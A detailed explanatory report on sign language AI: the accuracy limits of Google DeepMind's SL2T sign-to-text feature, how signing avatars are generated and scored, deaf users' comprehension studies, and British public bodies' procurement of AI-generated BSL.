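Google DeepMind published five of SL2T's translations beside the English that the interpreters had started from. Three are almost entirely accurate. The sentence about the Cook Islands keeps the lack of cities, the number of islands and the names of the two main ones, and a long sentence about income tax keeps the distinction between federal and local levels. The BSL and German systems of a few years ago were far less accurate.

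The remaining changes are small on the page:

| Original English | SL2T's English |
|---|---|
| "bird of prey" | "eats grey" |
| "claws like the Velociraptor" | "walks on two legs like a velociraptor" |
| The games "kicked off" | "Games start" |
| "wondering about their ancient ancestors?" | "reflect on their ancestors." |

The interpreter probably explained "bird of prey" as an animal that eats prey and fingerspelled "prey" quickly. SL2T got one letter wrong and wrote "grey", which makes no sense in the sentence. The mistake is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that the output was based on the fingerspelling. A model relying on general information about animals would more likely have written "eats meat".

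The missing claws are more worrying, because the English is fluent and someone reading only the English would not suspect that anything was missing. Google attributes this error to a depicting sign, in which the interpreter's hands would have shown the claws. SL2T left out the claws and applied the velociraptor comparison to walking instead.

Two of the five translations changed the tense. ASL verbs generally don't change form for the past, so a signer sets the time once and the viewer remembers it. A clip of a single sentence may not include the point where the signer set the time. Google labels this error "tense without context", which suggests that a longer stretch of signing would help. But adding the preceding English text raised the score of Tanzer's 2024 model only from 37.2 to 38.3, though a stronger model might make better use of it.

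Google doesn't list the lost question mark as an error, and it may not be one, because the original is a musing that begins with "Maybe one day" and the interpreter may well have signed it as a statement. Five examples chosen by the developer can't show how often any of these things happens, but they do show which kinds of error remain at a score of 70. Two of those kinds, depiction and meaning carried over from earlier signing, also occur in much weaker systems.

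### What landmarks keep and what they lose

Coordinates preserve a lot of information that glosses discard. In the BSL question about the book, the wrist coordinates trace the path of GIVE from the woman's place to the man's. Other coordinates show where a finger points and how far the head turns.

Yuan (2026), a Google product manager, says in the guide *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* that SL2T analyses facial expressions. Neither Yuan nor Google DeepMind lists the points that the model receives, so it is unclear how much of the face they cover. Tanzer's 2024 model used 85 of the points that MediaPipe Holistic can track, each with three coordinates, but SL2T may use a different set.

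A tilt of the head can distort MediaPipe Holistic's tracking of the brows, as happened in the study of Kazakh-Russian Sign Language. With enough training data, a model might learn to correct for this by comparing the brows with other points on the head. The score of 70 is little help in judging this, because an encyclopedia contains few questions and BLEURT can fail to detect a question lost in translation.

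Landmark points around the lips can record much of a mouthed word, but not the tongue. In ASL, "late" and "not yet" can have the same hand movement, with the tongue slightly out for "not yet". In 2024, Tanzer called such landmarks "fundamentally flawed", partly because they miss the tongue. SL2T's score suggests that these gaps have little effect on most encyclopedia sentences, but it doesn't measure their effect on everyday signing.

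Points on the eyelids don't show where a signer is looking, so SL2T would also need points on the irises to follow shifts of gaze in enactment. Without them, it could use head direction as a rough substitute.

The tracker has to estimate depth from a flat picture, which can be hard even for people. In Tanzer's human test, the deaf signer read "6,500" as "2,500" because the interpreter's hand was angled so that one raised finger hid another. Movement straight towards the camera is also hard to see, and a signer who means "I give you" moves the hand roughly that way.

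Tanzer notes that the landmark tracker can't handle hands with an unusual number or shape of fingers, so a signer with a missing finger may get much worse results, however good the translation model is.

Holding the phone also leaves only one hand for signing. SL2T accepts one-handed signing, which deaf people already use when they are carrying something, and Google DeepMind says its team worked to improve this feature. But signers have to stand the phone on a table if they want to sign with one hand while pointing with the other, or use both hands to show two cars colliding.

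The paired-sentence test could show whether SL2T shares SHuBERT's bias towards statements, but it requires the model's probabilities, which a phone keyboard doesn't display. Deaf signers could run a simpler check by signing the same sentence to the phone several times, with and without raised brows, and comparing the text.

### Encyclopedia sentences and everyday messages

FLEURS-ASL is a far better test than weather forecasts, but its sentences aren't much like text messages. Tanzer points out that Wikipedia mostly uses the third person and that the test has no dialogue and no topics or vocabulary specific to deaf people. Someone dictating to a phone will mostly use "I" and "you" and ask a lot of questions.

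The signing is also likely to contain less enactment than a conversation between friends. An interpreter translating a Wikipedia sentence about income tax has nobody to act out, whereas a friend describing an argument can act out both people.

Depiction may suffer for a related reason. Someone describing a crash they saw can set out the road and the cars before moving them, whereas an interpreter starts from an English sentence whose writer has already chosen what to mention and in what order. Tanzer asked the interpreters to sign as naturally as possible, but they couldn't move content from one sentence to another because each clip had to match its English. Three of the five interpreters tended to stay close to English word order unless they had a good reason not to.

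The test may still include depiction. The interpreters prepared carefully and were supposed to settle details that the English left open. If a sentence mentioned a "crash" without saying what crashed, they were to pick the most reasonable vehicle and use it consistently, presumably so that they could show it. The number of depicting signs in the test is unknown because its annotations only cover whole sentences.

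How much SL2T's weakness with depicting signs matters also depends on what people use the phone for. These signs are much more common in ASL narratives than in casual conversation, so the weakness might rarely matter in a message about lunch but could matter a great deal in an account of how an accident happened.

Short messages may also be difficult to translate. Tanzer notes that very short clips can be hard to understand without context, and the median FLEURS-ASL sentence lasts about 13 seconds, compared with about 5 in How2Sign. The FLEURS-ASL interpreters also worked in professional studios with clean backgrounds. Google says it tuned SL2T for problems such as delays, left-handed signers and movements that aren't signing, but its announcement has no scores for these conditions.

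### The advisory committee and low-stakes use

Google DeepMind says deaf people took part in every stage of the project. Sam Sepah, a deaf Google employee, conceived it, and deaf users and experts helped test it and assess its likely effects. Google also set up the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, which it describes as a group of deaf organisations from around the world and specialists in the subject. Its members are meant to influence what Google develops next.

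Google and the committee wrote a joint impact report on the first release. According to Google DeepMind, the report covers what SL2T can do and its current limitations, and the company intends to produce one for every major sign language release. On launch day, SiliconANGLE (2026) described the report as still to come. The joint report gives deaf organisations a formal role in describing the product's faults, which a benchmark score does not. But because Google created the committee and co-wrote the report, neither the committee nor the report is a substitute for an independent evaluation.

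The only finding from deaf testers in Google DeepMind's announcement is that they preferred signing to typing. The announcement leaves out how many people took part, what they signed and how often they had to correct the text. Being able to sign instead of type is a real benefit, especially for people who are less comfortable in written English. But the testers' preference is weak evidence of accuracy, because people aren't annoyed by errors they don't notice.

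The clearest public statement of a limit is the headline of Glenn's (2026) article for the language-industry outlet Slator, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. Most of the uses that Google DeepMind promotes, such as web searches, messages and drafts, fit that description. Neither its announcement nor Yuan's guide specifies which uses are excluded.

The boundary is hard to maintain because the keyboard works wherever a person can type. A user can sign a joke to a friend and, a minute later, a message to a pharmacist. If the message means "I took two pills" and the phone writes "I take two pills", the error is the same kind as "Games start" but could do much more harm.

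Users who read English easily can catch many such mistakes before sending the text, but Google DeepMind notes that deaf people vary greatly in how well they read and write. The people who would gain most from signing instead of typing may therefore be the least able to check the text.

### A dictation tool or an interpreter?

On December 1, 2026, Google extended the feature beyond the Pixel 11 to selected Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones, including the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 series, that have Android 17 and Google's Gemini Intelligence features (Schenck, 2026). In *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter*, Schenck tells readers who may never have met a signer that their phone is ready to be "your on-demand ASL interpreter".

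The product does much less than that description implies. SL2T only translates ASL into English. When a hearing person answers, Live Transcribe gives the deaf person written English, not ASL. A human interpreter works both ways and can stop to ask what somebody meant. Calling the product an "interpreter" also encourages people to use the phone when they would otherwise book a human interpreter, such as for a hospital appointment, where the stakes are seldom low.

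Other coverage was misleading in smaller ways. In *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that the phone would understand ASL "gestures" and transcribe them. Bonifacic (2026) also used "transcribe" in the title *DeepMind's newest model allows Pixel 11 devices to transcribe sign language*. Transcribing means writing words down in their original language, whereas turning ASL into English requires translation, as Google's own announcement explains. Readers who think of the task as transcription may expect errors like those in captions, such as an occasional misheard word, and not a fluent sentence that omits the claws.

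*Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026) rightly compares the feature to a translation from spoken Spanish. The article describes a video posted on Reddit in which the phone keeps up with a person signing continuously. The video is useful evidence that SL2T works at conversational speed outside Google's presentation. It doesn't test accuracy, which would require someone fluent in ASL to compare the text with the signing over many examples.

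Tanzer had warned about such demonstrations in 2024, after seeing people try a few signs on general-purpose models and declare that the models understood ASL. Often the context gave the answer away, or the translation was wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, got the word "brain" from a sentence about brain research because the sign points to the head. SL2T translates much better than those models, but a short video is still weak evidence of what it can do.

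Deaf people already had mixed reactions to SignGemma, according to *Sign Language AI and SignGemma* by Deaf Connect, an Australian deaf organisation. Deaf Connect asks whether AI will replace human interpreters, what that would mean for deaf culture, and whether a model can accurately interpret everyday conversational signing. SL2T makes the last question easier to investigate, because deaf signers can now try it on their own conversations.

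## Signing avatars and generated signing video

SL2T works in only one direction. Replying to a deaf person in ASL or BSL requires software that generates signing. That software has to specify details that an English sentence doesn't, such as how to use signing space and how the hand moves from one sign to the next.

### Joined recordings, scripted avatars and predicted poses

The simplest method is to record each sign once and play the recordings in order. Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation*, describe an open system of this kind called sign.mt. Its rules reorder the words of a sentence and drop some of them. It then looks up each remaining word in a dictionary of recorded skeletons and joins the skeletons together. In natural signing, neighbouring signs affect each other's movements. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues explain that simply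 joining recordings loses this effect and looks "robotic".

A script can instead describe how to make each sign, and software then moves a 3D figure to match. For the ASL sign "hello", the script might specify a flat hand at the forehead, a short outward movement and a friendly face. A script can also make the sign GIVE move from left to right and keep the eyebrows raised for the whole question, but a person or a program has to work out these instructions first.

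The third method is to train a neural network on examples. The network takes a sentence and predicts where each tracked point on the body should be in every frame, which produces a moving stick figure. Another model can then turn the stick figure into realistic video of a person. This method needs no dictionary, and the network can learn how real signers move between signs. But if the stick figure has no eyebrows, the video model has to fill them in, and the face may look lifelike but lack the eyebrow movement that marks a question.

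Each method can lose parts of the book question in its own way:

| | Joined recordings | Scripted avatar | Predicted poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brows | Each recording has its own expression, so nothing marks the whole sentence as a question | Still, unless the script includes them | Absent if the skeleton has no brow points, and often too weak if it does |
| Mouthing | Present only if the signer mouthed the word in the recording | Needs separate lip movements timed to the hands | Limited by the number of points around the mouth |
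| Use of space | GIVE keeps its dictionary direction, which can mean "I give you" | The script has to assign each person a place | The network has to guess the places and may swap them in the next sentence |
| Transitions | Jumps, or an artificial blend | A calculated path between two poses | Learned from signers, but sometimes too smooth |

Many recent networks build signing from motion tokens, short pieces of movement from a learned list, much as a language model builds text from pieces of words. Early token systems often captured large torso movements at the expense of the fingers and face, so some newer ones treat the hands separately. *SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026; not the British project of the same name) gives each hand its own list of 256 tokens, while the body and face share a list of 128. The shared list has to cover every combination of arm posture and facial expression,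 so small brow movements could easily get lost.

Another approach is to plan the facial and body signals explicitly. In *Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers*, Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues (2025) use a language model to work out these signals along with the signs, and other models then produce the poses and video.

### Why a network averages different versions

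One English sentence can have several correct signed versions. Suppose the training data contain two recordings of the book question. In one, the woman is on the left and the man on the right, so GIVE ends 30 cm to the right of the signer's midline. In the other, their places are reversed, and GIVE ends 30 cm to the left. Because the English is identical, a network that predicts a single position must predict the same one for both.

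Developers often train such networks to minimise the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded positions:

| Predicted end of GIVE | Squared error, first recording | Squared error, second recording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm right | 0 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 15 cm right | 225 | 2,025 | 1,125 |
| Midline | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The midline has the lowest error, although neither signer ended the sign there. The start of the movement, which is on the left in one recording and on the right in the other, also averages out to the middle. The sideways movement therefore disappears, along with the information about who gave the book to whom.

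Using plain distance instead of squared distance doesn't solve this. Every position between the two recorded ones then has the same average error of 30 cm, so training doesn't favor a real version over the middle.

Brow movements can average out too. In the BSL yes/no questions described earlier, 58% had raised brows, 26% had lowered brows and 16% had squinting. If raising or lowering moves the brows by 10 mm and squinting leaves them in place, the average is 0.58 × 10 − 0.26 × 10 = 3.2 mm upwards, about a third of a normal raise.

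A network can avoid averaging by picking one version. If it gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each and picks one, the hand moves the full distance in that direction. Motion tokens make this possible, but the network still has to make matching choices for the rest of the body and keep to them in the next sentence.

Jiang and colleagues compared a network trained on squared error with two versions of sign.mt. Thirteen native deaf signers of Swiss German, French and Italian Sign Language gave more than 11,000 ratings of the translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw only skeletons, including some taken from videos of real signers.

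| Signing | Deaf raters' average | Position error (lower is better) | Back-translation BLEU | Back-translation likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real signers | 76.6 | – | 15.05 | −32.9 |
| sign.mt, missing words fingerspelled | 22.0 | 0.60 | 3.46 | −39.3 |
| sign.mt, missing words left out | 30.1 | 1.65 | 6.89 | −67.6 |
| Neural network | 5.1 | 0.29 | 3.44 | −77.6 |

Position error ranks the three systems in the reverse order of the deaf raters. The network did best on this measure and worst with the raters, which is what averaging would produce. But the network was trained on only about 18,000 example sentences, so averaging may not be the only cause. The results don't show that joined recordings are better than neural networks in general, because one of the researchers developed sign.mt and the network was the team's own adaptation of a text translation system.

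Position error can work better with careful tuning. The best version in the study aligned the two skeletons in time and compared only the hands. Its correlation with the raters was 0.76, close to the correlation between raters (0.77). But within individual systems, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.26, so the measure was much better at separating good systems from bad ones than at finding a system's bad sentences. It also ignores the face, so it would not penalize a motionless one.

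### Back-translation

The other common way to score generated signing is back-translation. A sign-to-text model translates the signing into text, which is compared with the original sentence, usually using BLEU. *SignVerse-2M* (2026) applies this method first to the generated skeletons and then to the finished video, to check whether meaning was lost when the skeletons were rendered as a person.

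A high BLEU score shows that one translation model could recover the words, not that a deaf person could. For example, two avatars might sign "Did she give him the book?" One signs naturally, with raised brows and a clear movement from the woman's place to the man's, and the model writes "Has she handed the book over to him?" The other makes three jerky dictionary signs with a blank face, and the model writes "Did she give him the book?" because that sentence was common in its training data. The second avatar gets a perfect score and the first a very low one.

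Some sign language translation models kept most of their BLEU score when the hands were hidden. If researchers used one of these models to score an avatar signing German weather forecasts, the avatar might lose few points even if its hands were unreadable.

Fingerspelling may be another example. The original version of sign.mt spelled out any word it had no recording for, letter by letter. The deaf raters found this so tiresome that Jiang and colleagues switched to a version that left those words out, which got higher ratings. Yet the fingerspelling version scored much higher on back-translation likelihood, close to the real signers, probably because spelling out a word gives the model its exact letters. The comparison is rough because the two versions were not rated on exactly the same sentences.

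Back-translation can also give good signing a low score. The skeletons of real signers scored only 15.05 BLEU, so much of the loss came from the translation model or from BLEU itself. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the system was supposed to sign that blue often represents calmness, but the translation model returned an instruction to pick up a brush and straighten its fine hairs. You can't tell from the score whether the signing was wrong or the model misread it. Li and colleagues therefore use back-translation as a diagnostic rather than as a main measure of generated signing. Their translation model has the same design as their own system and was trained on the same dataset, which they acknowledge could bias the results.

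However, the method still has some use. Likelihood, which measures the probability the translation model assigns to the original sentence given the signing, works much like the paired-sentence test of ASL models. Jiang and colleagues found it the most consistent of the automatic measures they tried. Its overall correlation with the deaf raters' scores was 0.42, compared with 0.21 for back-translation BLEU. BLEU gave almost the same score to two systems that people had rated 22 and 5. They recommend likelihood as a main measure when a suitable model is available, with human evaluation as the final check.

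### A current model: SignFLIP

An, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SignFLIP*, built a single model that translates signing into text and text into signing. It uses a skeleton of 69 points, with 21 on each hand, 9 on the body and 18 on the face, and separate versions handle ASL and Chinese Sign Language. Each version learned from 600,000 to 700,000 pairs of signing and text, in three stages:

1. The model fills in missing stretches of real signing and learns to match signing with sentences of the same meaning.
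2. It learns to translate signing into text.
3. It learns to generate signing. Given a sentence, it predicts how many frames the signing will need and then produces all of them together.

During the last stage, the fingers tended to drift towards an average position. The researchers penalized errors in the position of the fingers relative to the wrist. They also trained the model's internal description of each movement to resemble the one it forms from real signing. Together, these changes reduced the position error on Chinese Sign Language from 0.044 to 0.025, but the researchers report that the hands still move too little and tend to "collapse toward mean poses".

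They scored the results by position error, back-translation and a small survey of professional signers, who rated 15 samples from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | ASL | Chinese Sign Language |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation BLEU, better of two earlier models | 3.95 | 4.87 |
| Back-translation BLEU, SignFLIP | 7.10 | 9.75 |
| Signers' rating, SignFLIP | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| Signers' rating, skeletons of real signers | 3.48 | 3.44 |

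SignFLIP's BLEU score is about twice that of the earlier models, but the signers rated its output close to the bottom of the scale. They didn't rate the earlier models, so it is unclear whether SignFLIP's signing is easier to understand than theirs.

The questionnaire was better designed than most because signers had to watch each sample without the text and write down what they thought it meant. But the published rating is an average of five questions, three of which are about continuity, posture and the clarity of the hands, so a smooth but meaningless movement could earn a middling score. The answers to the question about meaning would be more useful if they were reported separately.

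Skeletons of real signers scored only about 3.5, perhaps because a flat stick figure is hard to read even when the person signed well. An and colleagues plan to use 3D avatars instead. These figures are imprecise because there were so few raters and samples, but the gap between SignFLIP and real signing is large.

### What viewers understood

The most direct way to test an avatar is to ask people what they understood. *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues, 2025) tested one this way in Berlin with nine users of German Sign Language, most of them deaf. Participants wore a headset that made the avatar appear in the room, signing train announcements that the developers had prepared in advance, such as a delay or a change of track. After each announcement, participants repeated in German Sign Language what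 they had understood, and interpreters translated their answers into German. The researchers counted how many parts of each announcement, such as the time or place, participants had understood correctly.

On average, participants understood less than half of the parts of the announcements, and they didn't understand some announcements at all. The avatar had no mouthing, and its facial expression never changed. In German Sign Language, "Hannover" and "blue" have the same hand sign, so without mouthing a viewer has to work out the city from context. Some participants mistook "13" for "3" because the handshapes were similar.

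Times were among the better-understood parts, but the average gives every part equal weight. A passenger who understands a train's time but misses the change of track will still wait on the wrong platform.

The headset caused some of the errors. Participants often missed the start of an announcement because they were looking at the menu, unsure whether they had pressed the button. The study had no human signer for comparison, so it can't separate these problems from the quality of the signing. The team also lacked the expertise in German Sign Language to check its scoring fully, and only eight people completed the test. The confusion over "Hannover" is stronger evidence about the avatar itself, because a better menu would not fix it.

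Li and colleagues ran a larger study in which 12 deaf ASL users aged 20 to 30 judged signed replies to 1,000 signed questions from instructional videos. SignGPT translated each question into English, a separate language model wrote an answer, and SignGPT turned the answer into signing. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which of two systems had produced it.

| | SignGPT | MotionGPT, adapted for signing |
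|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 4.35 | 1.26 |
| Appropriateness of the reply | 3.67 | 2.71 |

SignGPT's signing scored higher for smoothness than for appropriateness, and Li and colleagues warn that smooth movement doesn't guarantee accurate meaning. The appropriateness scores may also be too high. MotionGPT's movement was so broken that it scored barely above the minimum for smoothness, yet its replies averaged 2.71 for content. Some raters may have picked out a sign or two and guessed the rest. A reply could also suit the question without matching the English answer the system was trying to sign.

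Many other studies make the task easier by giving viewers the meaning in advance. In *SeRV* (2026), five professional ASL signers saw the English text with three avatars and chose the one that conveyed it best. In *LLM Is a Good Conditioner* (2026), ten participants rated generated clips next to videos of the real signing. The paper's system beat an older one by about 3 points out of 10 on Chinese signing and 3.5 on German weather forecasts. These tests can show which system is better, but knowing the sentence makes unclear signing easier to follow, so even the best of three avatars could be incomprehensible without the text.

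*Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling* (2025) had five native BSL interpreters rate synthetic video, and found that visual appeal to non-signers didn't match the accuracy of the signing. A hearing manager who doesn't sign could easily choose an avatar that looks good in a demonstration but signs inaccurately.

### The case for fixed content

In a joint statement, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters warn against replacing human signers with avatars (WFD and WASLI, 2018). They are particularly concerned about information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, including news and emergency and political announcements. They argue that a translator has to consider the audience, context and purpose of a message, and that matching words to signs can't account for these.

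They do accept avatars for static customer information recorded in advance, such as where to queue at a station or check in at a hotel. Deaf people must have advised on whether the signed sentences are appropriate, and the service must not involve interaction or live signing. The technology has changed greatly since 2018, but these conditions are still sensible. In a much newer review, Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues similarly consider AI signing potentially suitable for transport announcements if deaf experts verify the quality, but never an adequate replacement for qualified interpreters in medical consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings.

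The developers first point to a shortage of interpreters. Wasserroth and colleagues cite an estimate of about 850 in Germany for some 80,000 people, and train stations cannot keep an interpreter on hand for every delay. They intend avatars for situations in which no interpreter is available. In practice, avatars may not stay limited to those situations. According to *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of legal, academic and community perspectives from across the EU, companies increasingly present avatars as a cheaper alternative to professional interpreters.

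Fixed content is also easier to check. The template for "The 10:15 train to Leeds will leave from platform 4" has 5.76 million versions if there are 200 destinations, 20 platforms and 1,440 possible departure times. Nobody could film them all, but deaf signers could check the template and every time, place and number that fits into it. They would also need to check a good sample of complete announcements, because problems with transitions and facial expression only appear once the parts are joined.

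Signapse, a company that sells generated BSL and ASL, promotes its technology for "real-time train announcements". It lists Network Rail, LNER and South Western Railway among its customers, and in 2026 it won a National Transport Award with South Western Railway. Transport companies are using the technology, but customers and awards are not evidence that deaf passengers understand it. The Berlin study tested a different avatar, so it doesn't settle the question either. An independent test could show deaf passengers announcements without captions and ask which train had changed, when it would leave and from where.

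Some of Signapse's newer products go beyond fixed content. SignStream offers live translation, and SignStream Chat turns any message a user types into a signed video. Deaf experts can test such a system on many examples, but they can't check every message before somebody sees it. These products therefore fall outside the uses that WFD and WASLI accept.

Medicine leaflets are a harder case because their text is complex and a mistake could hurt someone. But the text is fixed, so deaf experts can check the whole translation in advance. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim has provided a signing avatar for some of its package leaflets since 2021, using technology from the Austrian company SignTime. A company article, 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*, features the leaflet avatar for FRONTPRO, a medicine for pets. It claims that the avatar conveys the leaflet's full meaning and helps reduce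 the risk of medication errors. In the article, SignTime's founder explains that most deaf people in Germany have great difficulty with written language. That is a good reason to provide leaflets in sign language, but it isn't evidence that viewers understand this avatar.

A leaflet also has far fewer versions than a train announcement. A deaf translator could record the text on video, with all its facial grammar and mouthing, and re-record a section when the instructions change. An avatar may be cheaper to update or easier to adapt to many products. To justify using one for medicines, the makers would need to show that viewers can answer questions about the dose and warnings as accurately as people who watch a human signer.

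## British public bodies buying sign language AI

Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025) argue in *BSL is not for sale* that British public bodies are buying sign language AI without enough involvement from deaf people, and that this will predictably cause harm. In their account, the problems start with the purchase. If nobody who knows BSL helps write the contract, the supplier can train its system on whatever data it has, and the buyer may not discover the faults until deaf people are using the service.

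Hickman and Hagerty work at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge, and Powell works at Newcastle University. They drew on existing research in linguistics, deaf studies, AI and public administration. They didn't survey public bodies, audit contracts or test any system, and they don't name any case of AI signing harming someone in Britain. Their report is therefore better evidence of how a purchase could go wrong than of how often purchases do. The chair of the British Deaf Association (BDA) and the president of the World Federation of the Deaf wrote the foreword, and staff at Signly, a company that sells BSL technology, commented on drafts.

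### Who specifies and tests the system

Signapse's *BSL and ASL Website Translation* advertises real-time translation of a whole website through a signing overlay that takes one line of code to install. In May 2025 the company presented its work to the BSL Advisory Board, a group of mainly BSL users who advise the government. Signapse's representatives included Richard Bowden, one of the researchers behind the pointing study and *Beyond BLEU*. Board members asked how Signapse handles complaints, which subjects its system suits and how it might work alongside human interpreters (BSL Advisory Board, 2025). Any buyer should ask the same questions, but the published summary leaves out the answers.

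The Rail Delivery Group, which represents Britain's train companies, invited suppliers to propose a national BSL system under a contract worth an estimated £900,000 before VAT. In its description of the work, the group asks for real-time information that runs on any hardware or software and fits into digital channels, station screens and trains. The description doesn't cover the accuracy of the signing or who would check it, though the detailed tender documents may. It also doesn't require AI, so a supplier could propose recordings of human signers.

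Hickman and colleagues say that deaf linguists, deaf organisations and BSL users often have no role until there is a finished system to test, but they give no count. They point out that the government's guidelines on buying AI recommend teams with a mix of skills but don't specifically recommend including expertise from the affected community.

How early deaf people are involved affects what they can change. A tester may notice that an avatar's eyebrows never move, but if its skeleton has no eyebrow points, the supplier would have to rebuild much of the system to fix it. In one of the report's examples, a developer asked deaf users to judge an avatar's appearance separately from whether they understood its signing. A deaf linguist could have explained at the start that this is impossible, because a raised eyebrow is part of both the avatar's appearance and its signing.

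A buyer who doesn't sign has almost no way to notice a bad translation. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take a tablet twice a day, and the avatar signs "for two days". The movement looks fluent, and the English captions are correct because they come from the original leaflet, not the signing. A buyer who reads only the captions would approve the video.

Hickman and colleagues describe a similar case at a government roundtable, where a company demonstrated its system to ministers and major deaf organisations. They say the output didn't meet basic standards of communication, and they use the episode to show how a system can seem to work to people who don't know BSL. They don't name the company or specify the errors, so outsiders can't check the account.

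Buyers also get little help from official standards. In November 2025 Ian Murray, a technology minister, confirmed in a written answer that the government applies no specific accessibility standards to AI-generated BSL (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Government websites must meet the middle level of the international accessibility guidelines, but only the highest level, which is optional, covers BSL versions of recorded video. Murray did cite best-practice guidance that recommends but does not require an independent check of signed videos by a deaf-led BSL supplier. Such a check would probably catch the error in the leaflet.

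Two months later, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), Murray added that the Government Digital Service advises public bodies on accessible design and AI but doesn't provide BSL expertise, so each service has to find its own.

### What deaf witnesses told MPs

Days after the report's launch, the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee questioned three deaf witnesses about access to BSL. The witnesses gave evidence in BSL through four interpreters. One of the 25 questions was about AI (Women and Equalities Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

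Jo Atkinson, a clinical neuropsychologist and member of the BSL Advisory Board, saw "huge potential benefits" in AI. She thought software that can follow signing could also help in physiotherapy and sports coaching. But she told MPs that current avatars look good enough only to hearing people, are not usable, and should not be in service yet. She also warned the government against introducing them just to cut costs. She cited the telephone as a precedent, since Alexander Graham Bell invented it while trying to help deaf people and it then shut them out for decades.

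Rebecca Mansell, the BDA's chief executive, described video calls with developers who promised to solve deaf people's communication problems but couldn't sign. Some promoted special gloves, which don't capture the face or body. She complained that public bodies had given out millions of pounds in grants for AI and BSL, some of it to companies that knew nothing about the language. Craig Crowley, then co-chair of the Advisory Board, said its new technology group was working on a framework for developers.

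The witnesses have extensive relevant experience, but they presented no test results. Atkinson judged avatars in general, without distinguishing a fixed train announcement from a live conversation. Mansell urged the committee to read *BSL is not for sale*, but her organisation had helped review it, so her recommendation isn't independent.

The hearing was a one-off session outside any formal inquiry, according to the Women and Equalities Committee's *Access to British Sign Language* (2025). A formal inquiry normally ends with a report that the government must answer. The follow-up to this hearing included an exchange of letters with the education secretary about BSL for deaf children and their families.

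### What public bodies are using

It is hard to tell how much AI signing British public bodies use. Hickman and colleagues write that these bodies are already planning, piloting and deploying it in healthcare, education, employment and digital government. Two months later, Murray was "not aware of any digital public services" that used AI-generated BSL.

The report's examples are rail disruption maps by Signapse and websites by Signly, some of them for the NHS. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Signly's technology is meant to support human translators, not replace them, which leaves little evidence of AI signing in British healthcare.

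The evidence is better for the railways, which Murray may not have counted as a digital public service. *World Hearing Day 2026* (2026), by DFTO, which owns the nationalised train companies, praises South Western Railway for adopting Signapse's AI. Zero Project's profile of Signapse, *AI-driven photorealistic sign language translation for public communication*, puts the number of British stations using the AI at 2,500 by mid-2025.

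However, Network Rail told the government that it uses pre-recorded BSL videos instead of AI-generated signing because of feedback from deaf people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Transport*. The accounts may conflict because different companies run different stations, or because people disagree about whether software that joins recorded clips counts as AI. Hickman and colleagues recommend requiring every public body to publish what it uses, which would reduce the need to guess.

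### From a bad translation to a duty recorded as met

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include booking an interpreter. They must also consider how their decisions affect equality. The BSL Act 2022 recognises BSL as a language of England, Wales and Scotland. It makes ministerial departments report on their use of BSL in public communications but gives individual signers no new rights.

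Hickman and colleagues call deaf-led purchasing a legal necessity. They rely partly on guidance from the equality regulator, which treats engagement with affected groups as implicit in the duty to consider equality. This is a good argument for consulting deaf people before buying a system, but a weaker one for giving them authority over the purchase, which Hickman and colleagues also want.

The worst outcome would be a chain of failures in which AI makes access worse while official records show an improvement. Some of those failures already happen without AI.

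| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer accepts signing that deaf people can't follow | Feared, with some support | The roundtable demonstration and Atkinson's testimony, but no audited purchase |
| The system mistranslates something in a clinic or court | Feared | No British case in the report |
| Staff don't book an interpreter because a system exists | Feared | Interpreters already fail to appear, for other reasons |
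| A patient doesn't understand a diagnosis or gives consent without understanding | Documented, without AI | Patients' accounts of missing or unqualified interpreters |
| The public body records its duty as met | Feared | Official counts of BSL content don't measure quality |

*Locked out* (Atkinson, 2025), a review of health and social care for the Advisory Board, cites research in which 80% of BSL users had been promised an interpreter who then didn't attend. About half had not understood their diagnosis, treatment or medication. One widow described the appointment at which her husband was told he had motor neurone disease. Seven medical staff were in the room, and the only interpreter was an unqualified trainee who couldn't understand his signing. The letter that followed was full of errors.

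These accounts show how much damage failed communication can do, and a fluent but inaccurate avatar could do the same kind of damage. Many patients now get no interpreter at all, so a fair trial of AI in a clinic would have to compare it with the service that patients actually receive, as well as with a qualified interpreter.

Suppose a hospital buys a tablet that signs whatever a doctor says. A receptionist sees that a patient uses BSL, books the tablet instead of an interpreter and ticks the box for communication support. The record looks complete even if the patient understands nothing. Government departments have rules that should prevent this. Departments must offer deaf people another way to make contact, such as a meeting with a BSL translator. Murray confirmed in a second answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, that this would still apply if a service used AI-generated BSL.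 But this rule depends on people being able to complain when staff ignore it, and Atkinson told MPs that deaf people can't make complaints in BSL.

The UK government's annual figures wouldn't show whether viewers could understand an AI translation either, because they only count what departments publish. The *British Sign Language (BSL) fourth report 2026* (2026) records 198 new BSL communications by departments in the year to April 2026, up from 140 the year before. The figures exclude individual requests for interpreters and everything done by arm's-length bodies. For one consultation, on guidance about Down's syndrome, the health department made 31 BSL videos, which had 91 views between them. An unintelligible AI video would presumably be counted the same way as a good translation, though there is no sign that this has happened.

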